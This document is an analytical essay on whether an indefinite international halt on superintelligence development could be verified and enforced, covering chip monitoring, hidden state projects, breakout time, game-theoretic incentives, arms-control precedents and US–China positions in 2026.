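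Inspectors could start with these methods, but they would need to be on site all the time. Better hardware might let them monitor chips remotely. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two ways to govern AI through hardware, controlling where chips go and changing how companies design them. Changing the design needs new technology, because a determined state could probably get round the security features of today's chips. Scher and colleagues expect chips that could resist such a state to take two to five years to develop, and think retrofitting older chips might take another one or two. Until then, any chips that inspectors could not monitor adequately would have to stay switched off.

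The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and thinks equipment to monitor data centres could be ready in one or two years, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that the United States speed up this work, although Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm.

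Inspections also expose secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws this warning from nuclear arms control, where measures that gave one side more assurance revealed more about the other. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests would need. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal, since these were hard to detect. AI data centres may also hold military secrets and private data, and the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. But a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project at these sites.

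### People who might talk

Inspectors would interview AI researchers, check their employment records, and place auditors in organisations whose projects resemble banned research. Governments could start doing this at once. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum abroad.

Whistleblowers may be the best hope of exposing a secret state project, because even one that carefully divided up the work would employ many people, and some of them might fear what they were building. Interviews look less promising because the draft lets a researcher's own government oversee them to prevent misconduct, and few scientists would reveal a state secret with an official from their government present.

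If a tip seemed credible, inspectors could demand to see the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. But these inspections would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, but inspectors still would not know what was inside.

### How far a hidden project could get

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. In one branch of its scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the total, which looks inconsistent with the estimate that about 1.5% of chips would go unlocated.

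The figures are closer if the 1.5% refers to China's own chips, as Alexander's explanation suggests. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson gives China 8% of the world's computing power before the deal, or about 16 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents. Hiding 1.5% of China's share would give a secret project about 240,000. The scenario's 500,000 is about twice as many, or 3% of China's stock, which is a reasonable margin for error given that smugglers had already brought more than 500,000 into China by the end of 2025. But if 1.5% of all the world's chips ended up in one secret project, it would have three million.

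Even 500,000 is a lot. At the speed assumed earlier for 16 hidden chips, the project could match the largest training runs of 2025 in

10^26 ÷ (500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 500,000 seconds,

or about six days. The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Researchers need chips for their experiments as well as for the final training run, and in the scenario the legal projects have about 200 times as much computing power for research. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the secret project both stays hidden and advances fast enough at less than 10%.

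This estimate may not apply to a halt. Under Plan A, companies publish their methods, so a secret project can copy them. A ban on research would remove that help and might slow the project down. But the legal projects in Plan A keep improving, so a secret one has to catch up with them before it becomes decisive. During a halt, legal projects would stop improving, and a modest advance by a secret one might be enough. Plan A also relies on new tools, such as reliable lie detectors, to rule out secret projects by 2040. If governments stopped AI development, those tools might arrive much later or not at all.

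### What a longer halt adds

Suppose that a secret project needs ten years and that inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it each year. These numbers are only illustrative. The chance that it stays hidden until it succeeds is

(1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 11%.

In a ten-year pause, even a project that began on the first day would finish only as the pause ended. In a halt that lasts a century, there is time for several. If somebody starts one every 20 years, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is

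1 − (1 − 0.107)^5 ≈ 43%.

To keep this below 10%, inspectors would need about a 32% chance of finding each project every year. The result also depends heavily on how long a project takes and how well its founders hide it:

| Assumptions | Share of projects that succeed | Chance of at least one success in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% yearly chance of detection, ten years' work | 11% | 43% |
| 32% yearly chance, ten years' work | 2% | 10% |
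| 20% yearly chance, five years' work | 33% | 86% |
| 35% for half the projects and 5% for the rest, ten years' work | 31% | 84% |

The last row has the same average detection rate as the first, but the chance of failure almost doubles because inspectors quickly find the careless projects and rarely find the careful ones. A high average detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a halt is secure, since an inspectorate that catches many cheats may still be missing those that matter.

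It is hard to say whether 20% a year is realistic. Over ten years, it means finding 89% of projects. For comparison, Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists uncover about a quarter of smuggled chips, with a plausible range from 10% to 80%. A large project that runs for ten years offers more chances of discovery than a single shipment, but a government can also protect it better. A high risk of getting caught might also deter some attempts, leaving fewer than five.

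Taking the AI Futures Project's upper figure of 10% for each attempt instead, the chance that one of five succeeds is 41%.

### Guarding the chips or dismantling them

A state might also break the rules openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its chips for a forbidden project. Breakout time is how long the project would then take to succeed, and therefore how long other states would have to stop it.

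Suppose the forbidden system needs 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the largest training runs of 2025. A state with a million H100s would need about eight years to train it, and a state with ten million less than ten months. Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's total implies that the world had around 22 million at the end of 2025. If no state had AI chips or the factories to make them, Scher and colleagues think breakout might take a decade or more.

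Scher and colleagues would keep the chips anyway. People could continue using today's AI, and states would have a reason to join the treaty, since members could own and use chips that outsiders could not buy. They also believe that inspectors can monitor the chips well enough, so the extra breakout time does not clearly justify switching everything off. They call this a compromise between what would work and what governments might accept, and concede that it may not be the best one. The draft treaty would also let the United States and China cap the number of new chips each year, so that breakout time does not shrink too far.

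Plan A instead involves building many more chips. Davidson compares this to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures out of dry tinder to study and guide the fire. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while governments hold back improvements in software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. By that estimate, if the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without Plan A, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

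Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. The main drawbacks are that software improvements leak to secret projects more easily, and that AI built this way may be harder to make safe. Forethought treats the choice as uncertain and is broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

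Davidson also notes that a faster explosion adds little danger if a slow one was already 99% likely to kill everyone. But speed also determines whether anyone could intervene, so it still matters to someone who thinks alignment is impossible. With a breakout time of one day, a halt fails almost as soon as one country decides to end it.

Dismantling AI chips seems wasteful for a ten-year pause, since people would soon want them back. It makes more sense in an indefinite halt, because governments would otherwise have to guard the chips for generations without a serious lapse. But governments might not need to destroy any chips if they closed the factories. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the legal stock and any hidden chips would gradually wear out.

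People would lose most of the AI they already use. The hidden chips would also matter more while they lasted. One participant in the debate over Plan A pointed out that 100,000 secret chips give a country little advantage if its rivals have many millions, but might give it a large one if its rivals have none.

### From export controls to sabotage

The draft treaty starts with mild measures. Members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States and China could together order more monitoring, require the offender to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

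If these measures failed, the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. It could not occupy territory or use the attack to overthrow a government, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat is more likely to deter a violation.

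The milder measures have a mixed record. Export controls have slowed the flow of chips to China, but smuggling may have supplied about a third of the country's AI computing power. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Sabotage has sometimes worked temporarily. In 2010, the Stuxnet computer program, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges.

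Sanctions also take time to work, so breakout time affects which measures a government can use. Other governments can negotiate, impose sanctions and wait if a violator needs ten years to build data centres and factories, but they may have to choose between force and doing nothing if it needs only ten months. Guarding the chips instead of dismantling them keeps more of AI's benefits, but it shortens breakout time and so makes a military crisis more likely.

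The draft treaty also has a gap where it most needs to work, because the United States and China would each have a veto and could stop its council from acting against them. If one used its veto, the other would have to decide alone whether to attack a nuclear power.

### Airstrikes and nuclear-armed states

In his March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky had already accepted the use of force. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips. He thought they should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war between nations, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

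Some critics called this reckless. One argued that the plan made sense for someone more than 99% sure of doom, as Yudkowsky seemed to be, but was insane if the risk was under 20%, as the critic said most AI experts believed. Another thought that people whose estimates differ greatly from other experts' should be especially careful about recommending extreme actions.

Defenders replied that governments already enforce some arms agreements with an implied threat of force. They expected diplomacy and sanctions to come first, and thought most small countries would give in before anyone attacked. Some took "rogue" to mean criminals or terrorists. But even a terrorist's data centre is normally in some country, and bombing it without that country's permission is an attack on that country.

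Supporters also pointed to the Israeli airstrikes that destroyed an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected secret nuclear site in Syria in 2007. Neither led to a full-scale war. Scher and colleagues add the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. These cases show that states sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, and that the result need not be a catastrophe.

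But the attackers had nuclear weapons and none of the three targets did. The cases are therefore a useful guide to confronting a small country but a poor one to attacking China, Russia or the United States. A data centre also differs from a reactor because its owner can copy a trained model elsewhere before a strike, which would then destroy the chips but not the AI.

An indefinite halt makes the problem worse because more than one attack may be needed. Suppose each attack to stop a violation by a nuclear power carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, and one was needed every 20 years. The risk over a century would be about 23%. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might accept even that risk, but would have good reason to look for another way to stop a nuclear power.

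Plan A's switches and foreign data centres would provide a deterrent against open defiance, which the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction". America's data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded permission from the other to keep running.

Davidson doubts this would work. The victim would have to detect a violation and destroy the data centres within days, or perhaps hours, while the violator tried to disable the switches and defend its sites. Davidson worries most that the victim would decide not to act. If America cheated and China destroyed America's data centres, America would destroy China's in return. To prevent a quick recovery, each would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and much of its AI-run industry.

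China's leaders would accept such losses only if they still thought an uncontrolled superintelligence would be worse, and they may find that hard to believe fifty years into a halt.

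## Whether states would agree to a halt without an end date, and keep to it

Inspections and sanctions are useful only if the main AI powers want a halt. That depends largely on what they expect superintelligence to do for the state that builds it. If it would obey its builder, it is an enormous prize, and a state that stops racing for it takes a serious risk. There is no such prize if nobody can control superintelligence, so the failure of alignment research could make states more willing to halt, even though it makes most other parts of a halt harder.

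### When racing pays

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to halt or race. The scores below are invented:

- Both states keep the halt: 0.
- A state has the only controlled superintelligence: +10.
- A state lives under its rival's controlled superintelligence: −10.
- A catastrophe kills everyone: −100.

Racing also costs 2 points, and if both states race, each has an even chance of winning. One state's average score then depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is:

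| | No chance of catastrophe | 50% chance | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | +8 | −47 | −102 |
| Both race | −2 | −52 | −102 |
| Its rival races alone | −10 | −55 | −100 |

If both states are sure they can control superintelligence, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score −2, although both would score 0 if neither raced.

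If two states are both sure that superintelligence would destroy whoever builds it, neither gains by racing, even if the other races. Each still wants inspections, because it cannot know what the other believes and would also be destroyed if the other mistakenly built superintelligence.

At a 50% chance, a state should halt if it expects its rival to halt, and race if it expects its rival to race, since the danger would then exist anyway and the state might at least win by racing. It is stable for both states to halt or for both to race, and the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. Inspections are most valuable here because they can change those expectations.

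With these scores, racing is always better if the chance of catastrophe is below about 7%, and halting is always better if it is above 80%. Different scores would give different limits.

The states may also disagree about the chance of catastrophe. Suppose one puts it at 2% and the other at 90%. The optimistic state expects to gain about 6 points by racing alone, so it races. The pessimistic state then expects to lose about 91 points, and it cannot reduce that loss by racing too. If the second state instead put the chance at 50%, it would join the race the optimistic state started, despite thinking catastrophe as likely as not.

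The pessimist could try to compensate the optimist for halting, since the halt is worth far more to the pessimist than racing is to the optimist. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and sanctioning those that still refuse. But if the halt has no end date, the pessimist has to keep compensating the optimist indefinitely, and the optimist can keep asking for more.

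Being ahead makes a state less willing to halt, much as optimism does. A state that had an 80% chance of winning the race and saw no danger would score +4 if both raced, which is better than its score from a halt. It would prefer a mutual halt only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 4%. The state that is behind has more reason to halt. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason China might accept Plan A, since an enforced tie is better than losing.

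### What evidence of futility would change

If both states accepted credible evidence that nobody can control superintelligence, they would move towards the last column. The evidence would remove the main reason for a short pause, but it would make a lasting halt easier to agree on, because neither state would be giving up a superintelligence it could control.

Evidence that alignment is impossible would have to convince both the American and Chinese governments. If an American company announced it, Chinese officials might suspect a trick to make China stop. A mathematical proof would be best, since each country's experts could check it. Experiments that each country could repeat on its own models would be next best. A long record of failure, the most likely kind of evidence, would be much less persuasive, because an optimistic government could always believe that its own researchers would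 do better.

Even with proof that sufficiently capable AI cannot be controlled, states would still want the most capable AI they could control, for their armies and economies. They would have reason to race up to the point where control fails, and nobody knows where that point is.

### What an end date does

A halt is easier for governments to agree to if it has an end date, because they can tell companies and voters how long the sacrifice will last and promise them the benefits of safe AI afterwards.

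An end date also tells everyone when to be ready for the restart. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to build almost no new battleships until the end of 1936, and Britain began building two on 1 January 1937. During an AI pause, states could build power stations, train engineers and store up ideas for when it ended. A rival might not be able to tell these preparations from plans to cheat. As the date approached, a state would also lose less by leaving early.

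If alignment research cannot succeed, nobody can deliver the safe superintelligence that a temporary halt promises, and states' preparations for the end of the halt only make resuming development more dangerous. A halt with no end date gives states less reason to prepare. But states that joined in the hope of building superintelligence one day would gradually lose that hope as the research kept failing, and would then stay only if they feared superintelligence enough.

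The default outcome when an agreement's term runs out may matter more than whether it has a term. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to either make it permanent or extend it for a further fixed period. A majority could decide, and letting the treaty lapse was not an option. In 1995 they made it permanent.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a fixed end date. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and could be extended only once, by five years, according to the Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026). When the extension ran out in February 2026, keeping limits in place would have required a new agreement between two governments that were barely cooperating.

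### How long a deal might last

Lifland's estimate, a 35–40% chance that a deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years, is the most explicit forecast available. If the risk is the same every year, this comes to about 8–10% a year. The table compares it with the risks that a century-long halt could tolerate:

| | Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
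|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's estimate | 8–10% | 13–18% | Less than 0.02% |
| Even chance of a century | 0.7% | 87% | 50% |
| 90% chance of a century | 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

A halt would have an even chance of lasting a century only if the yearly risk of its ending fell to less than a tenth of Lifland's estimate. For a 90% chance, the risk would have to fall to about an eightieth of that estimate or less.

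Lifland attaches wide error bars to the figure. He was also thinking of Plan A, and guesses that a full shutdown would be somewhat more fragile. But he attributes only about half of the risk to the deal dissolving, and governments might be able to repair a deal that was only impaired. If only dissolution is counted, the risk is about 4% a year, and the deal has a 41–46% chance of lasting 20 years.

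The assumption of a constant risk matters even more. Suppose that half of possible deals are fragile, with a 25% risk of failing each year, and half are sturdy, with a 0.5% risk. About 39% of deals would then fail within five years, in line with Lifland's estimate, but 45% would last 20 years and 30% would last a century. A deal that survived its first five years would have an 80% chance of being sturdy. So even a good five-year forecast is little help in predicting whether a deal would last a century. The example does suggest that the early years would be especially dangerous for a deal, and that governments would probably learn a lot from them.

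### What happened to earlier restraints

Some moratoria on research ended quickly. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules, such as doing the riskiest work in sealed laboratories. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more dangerous. It lifted the moratorium in 2017, after setting up a system to review each project. In 2025, it paused funding for such work again.

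Both moratoria bought time in the way supporters of a limited slowdown hope to. Officials found precautions they considered good enough, although nobody proved that the research was safe. If alignment is impossible, no precautions would be good enough for superintelligence, though officials might still wrongly conclude that some were.

The nuclear test moratorium that Barnett cites began in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspectors. It broke down in September 1961, when the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing and carried out dozens of tests within about two months. The lasting ban came with the treaty of 1963.

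Longer-lived restraints have a mixed record:

| Restraint | How long it lasted | Did anyone do what it was meant to prevent? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on nuclear tests above ground (1963) | Still in force | Yes. France and China stayed out and kept testing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | Still in force | Yes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Still in force | Yes. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
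| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 30 years | Yes, after the United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1988) | 31 years | Yes. The United States left, accusing Russia of cheating |
| New START (2011) | 12 years until Russia suspended it | Inspections stopped, and the limits expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2016) | 2 years until the United States left | Yes. Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
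| National bans on human cloning (from the 1990s) | Still in force | No confirmed case |

The four treaties that broke down lasted about 75 years between them, which suggests a risk of breakdown of about 5% a year. That overstates the risk because it leaves out treaties that survived. Adding the test ban and the NPT brings the total to about 195 years and the risk down to 2%. This is a small, hand-picked sample, but it suggests Lifland may be too pessimistic about agreements in general. Even so, a 2% annual risk is about three times too high for a treaty to have a 50% chance of lasting a century.

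The last column of the table is more worrying, because an AI halt would fail the first time someone built an uncontrollable superintelligence. A nuclear weapons treaty can fail to stop North Korea and still be worth having, because one more nuclear state does not end the world. If a single violation counts as failure, the bans on cloning are the only clear success in the table.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is probably the closest parallel to a covert AI project. The Soviet Union had helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it violated the convention with a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, an anthrax leak from the programme killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Even so, Western governments learned the programme's real extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The convention had no inspectors, so this case is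 a poor guide to how long a secret project could survive under MIRI's treaty. But it shows that a great power may sign a ban and then violate it on a very large scale.

### Why some restraints lasted

Restraint has lasted best where states had little reason to break it. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty still let nuclear powers develop weapons by testing underground. A cloned human would give a country no military or economic advantage. Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and the treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear power. A controlled superintelligence would be worth far more than anything states gave up in these cases, so the precedents offer little hope for a lasting halt if states believe they can build one. If they accept that nobody can, superintelligence looks more like human cloning, which few governments want anyway.

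Violations of the test ban were also easy to spot, because distant instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. Large data centres are nearly as conspicuous today, but better algorithms would make a forbidden project smaller and harder to find. The test ban also had a clear line between what it allowed and prohibited, whereas nobody knows exactly which AI systems would be too dangerous.

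Besides cloning, many countries prohibit editing the genes of embryos that will become children, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. He and a small team had broken a rule that almost everyone supported. A Chinese court sent him to prison, but the children had already been born. A small team could break an AI halt in the same way if building a dangerous system ever took only a few chips.

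Several agreements failed for reasons that had little to do with the weapons they limited. Talks on what should follow New START stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The following year, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and refused inspections. The Indian defence think tank CENJOWS (2026) traces the breakdown to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The United States left the Iran deal after a change of president, partly because some of the limits would expire.

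A century-long halt would have to survive many wars and elections. It would also begin at a bad time. In *Three arms control proposals for a post-New START world*, Rodgers and Horschig (2026) connect the expiry of the New START treaty with more territorial disputes, weaker alliances and the erosion of international institutions.

### Where the governments stand

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has proposed a halt. Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September. The next day, President Trump played down the idea of government action, saying that America was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused its critics of "fearmongering", and a state-run newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

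The Chinese objection was mostly to the terms. Amodei had asked for China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep restricting its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked what cooperation would look like on those terms. The Chinese government may see a slowdown that preserves America's lead as a way for America to win the race. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by letting members buy and use monitored chips.

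Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington later that month. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI. Before the summit Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, while Xi called for keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

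America and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks in November. But Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said America led by a year or more, and he saw no reason to share the technology while ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months. In the game above, a leader who saw little danger would reason much as Trump did.

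The tone changed somewhat in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump acknowledged that AI had some bad elements but rejected any global regulation that might restrain it, Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

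A day later Trump told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same briefing, he said American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad, which would rule out Plan A's proposal to put America's data centres in Mongolia.

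Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Leading AI companies agreed in an accord with the Trump administration to hire external auditors by the end of December and adopt minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures might make companies more careful, but they do not limit how capable a model may be.

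Both governments are therefore acting as if superintelligence is more likely to be a prize than a disaster, or at least as if the other side thinks so. But Trump took only two months to go from leaving AI alone to promising joint guardrails, so their positions may not be fixed.

### MIRI's council and its six stages

A halt could in principle come from the United Nations, which has already set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The London think tank Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to weaken agreements until everyone can accept them.

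Scher and colleagues would start with the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, as the first members of an Executive Council. The council could later admit other states with significant power over AI development. A small council would make the treaty quicker to change, but most countries would have to accept rules they had no vote on.

Scher and colleagues think America and China could bring in nearly everyone else. They would need to, because a halt covering only those two would let the next country catch up, probably in a couple of years. The NPT is a partial precedent. Almost every state eventually joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan did not, and all three built nuclear weapons.

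A member could leave if it decided that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making machines. After it left, other states could still attack any project to build superintelligence on its territory.

Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with such strict terms for withdrawal. A small country might comply with them, but America or China could expel the inspectors and keep its chips. If it had ten million H100s, its notice period would be long enough to finish the 10^29 FLOP training run considered earlier.

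Because neither government is ready to sign such a treaty, Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to one in six stages:

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration. They renounce certain uses of AI, including striking first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and other vital systems. They also begin to track chips and develop methods of verification.
2. Their officials set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems every year, and notify each other before large training runs.
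3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test inspection methods on each other.
4. They put the full treaty into effect.
5. The world uses the halt to solve alignment and other problems.
6. It builds superintelligence safely.

The 2026 agreements contain pieces of the first two stages. The understanding on military AI resembles a joint declaration, and the incident channel resembles the secure communications of the second stage. But neither country has agreed to tell the other about its training runs or to let the other count its chips.

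The Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* that states almost always begin with narrow, practical measures and build on them, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. For AI, it suggests a common definition of a serious incident and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one. But the aviation and nuclear systems grew because governments wanted people to keep flying and using nuclear power, so they are weaker evidence that incident reporting would lead to a halt.

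Arms control is a closer comparison, and it was slow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963 but did not sign a treaty that sent inspectors to each other's missile bases until December 1987, more than 24 years later. At that pace, the AI incident channel of 2026 would lead to inspections in about 2051. A serious accident might speed things up, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the hotline, but governments cannot count on a survivable accident frightening enough to change their minds.

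The last two stages assume that alignment research succeeds. If it cannot succeed, the path ends at the fourth stage, with a treaty that both countries signed partly in the hope of building superintelligence later. They would be more likely to stay in the treaty if the joint testing in earlier stages had also examined whether superintelligence could be controlled. Each government would then have seen the failures in its own laboratories and would not have to rely on its rival's reports.
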